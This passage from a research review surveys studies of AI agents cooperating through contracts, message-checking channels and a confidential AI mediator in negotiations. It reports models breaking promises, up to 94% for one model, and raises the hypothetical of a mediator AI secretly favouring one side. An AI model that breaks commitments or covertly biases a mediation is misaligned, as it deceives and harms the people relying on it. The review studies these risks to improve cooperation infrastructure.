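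Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the same averages. They come from the same experiment, with more than 50,000 decisions by the same six models, so the article isn't independent confirmation. (It counts five games because it includes the Stag Hunt, which the paper used as an additional check.)

The article suggests that the ranking arises because a contract states openly how the incentives have changed and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate, while a record of past behaviour needs interpretation. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of the arrangements. A reputation system might do better if the agents first agreed on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde is still studying whether stronger agents could exploit weaker ones under such arrangements.

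### Bargaining over the contract

A contract can stop an agent from breaking its promises, but somebody has to negotiate the terms first. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game for two players, Red and Blue. To cross the four-by-four board, each player has to give up a chip of the right colour for every square. Red starts with mostly red chips and Blue with mostly blue ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

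The players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, nothing forced them to keep those promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. The average across the six models was 32%.

On some boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help. Wyse and colleagues call Red the stronger player on these boards. The same model played both sides, so Red was stronger only in its position.

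In one type of contract, the players agreed which squares each would pay for, and software enforced the agreement. This raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where Red was stronger, Blue's average score rose by 68% and Red's didn't change significantly. In about half of those contracts, the two players paid for the same number of squares, although Red didn't need any help.

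Another type of contract let the players agree to transfer points at the end. These contracts were much less even. Only one player was due to receive points from the other on 39% of the boards where Red was stronger, and on 74% for the Qwen models. When Red presented its terms as "take it or leave it", it secured an average of 7.4 more points than it promised to give. The side with the better outside option can therefore use the contract to get better terms before either side has made a promise it could break.

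Still, 7.4 points is not a lot in a game where Blue gets about 70 points for reaching the goal by a shortest route and nothing if it is stranded. Red also gives up 5 points for every chip it spends on Blue, so some of the payment is fair compensation. Red could have demanded much more, up to the limit of 20 points per transfer.

Wording also mattered, and a vague contract can be worse than none. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with the enforceable list of squares. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it during the game, the figure was 46%. The players tended to assume that such a contract had settled everything, so they arranged too few of the extra trades they still needed.

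### One tool for both sides

Another way to prevent one-sided adoption is to build the tool into the channel that both agents use. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote formal rules for negotiation messages and added software that checks each message before the other agent sees it. The software sends back any message that breaks the rules, such as one that refers to a deadline that has passed. An agent that negotiates through this channel can't opt out of the checks.

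The system's test was a simple trade in which two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the maximum.

Two small Llama models each negotiated 30 times per condition. In free conversation, the smaller model reached agreement 90% of the time and the larger one 93%. With the formal rules, both always reached agreement. The true improvement was smaller, because two of the smaller model's three recorded failures were agreements that the scoring software had missed. With message checking, deal quality rose only from 75% to 78% of the maximum for the smaller model, but from 76% to 83% for the larger one. Checking also made both models' results more consistent than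 the formal rules alone did.

The same study shows that common rules can't guarantee honest bids. In an auction, the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. The software could check whether a bid was valid, but not whether it was honest. The top bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. This did no damage in this case, since the next bidder valued the item at 65 and all of those bids were high enough to win.

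A neutral mediator can do more, because it can look for a better deal itself. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested one with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the first deal was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they had agreed, promising to keep their answers confidential. It then proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

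The timing of disclosure matters. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still open, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the buyer has a signed deal to fall back on, revealing the deadline is much less risky, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for people without it. The mediator kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and mostly added practical terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

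Earlier software for improving signed deals had much less success. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements ended up with a better one. People using that system had to reopen the negotiation, while the new one required only a short interview and a yes or no.

The evidence for real gains is weaker than the acceptance rate suggests. The researchers measured satisfaction but not the value of the extra terms, and the comparison group had no interview. Some participants may simply have liked the attention or the idea of a "win-win" offer. The negotiators were people, so we don't know whether AI agents would reveal as much or judge the proposals as well.

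The design does solve the problem of the lone user, however. If M is what an agent gets when both sides take part, the adoption game becomes:

| | Other side takes part | Other side doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Take part** | M | P |
| **Don't take part** | P | P |

S and T disappear because the mediator can't change the deal for only one side. Either side can reject a proposal, so M should be at least as high as P for an agent that can tell whether a proposal is good for it. Skilled bargainers therefore don't need to refuse the tool to protect their advantage. For example, a seller who has won a high price keeps it unless a new deal is even better for them.

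But the two sides now have to trust the mediator with information they wouldn't give each other. If that information leaked, a party could lose more than it would from using the workflow alone. Yang and Nyarko's argument for disclosure also fits a single sale best. A supplier that learns about a buyer's tight deadlines after one contract can use that knowledge when negotiating the next.

The mediator's loyalty is another concern. Yang and Nyarko discuss the legal objection that a profit-making platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several clients at once. Yang and Nyarko consider the objection less serious for a mediator that handles one transaction and doesn't make money from what it learns. A commercial service might not fit that description.

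The right to reject a proposal protects each side from a worse deal but doesn't ensure that they share the improvement equally. Many participants talked about public recognition in their interviews, and a buyer who would happily thank the seller in public could tell the mediator that this would be a burden and get something in return. The mediator could also consistently favour one side, and the other would still accept because each new deal was slightly better than the last. Neither side could detect this from its own interview. Somebody would have to compare both interviews with the proposals, and both sides would have to trust that person with their secrets as well.
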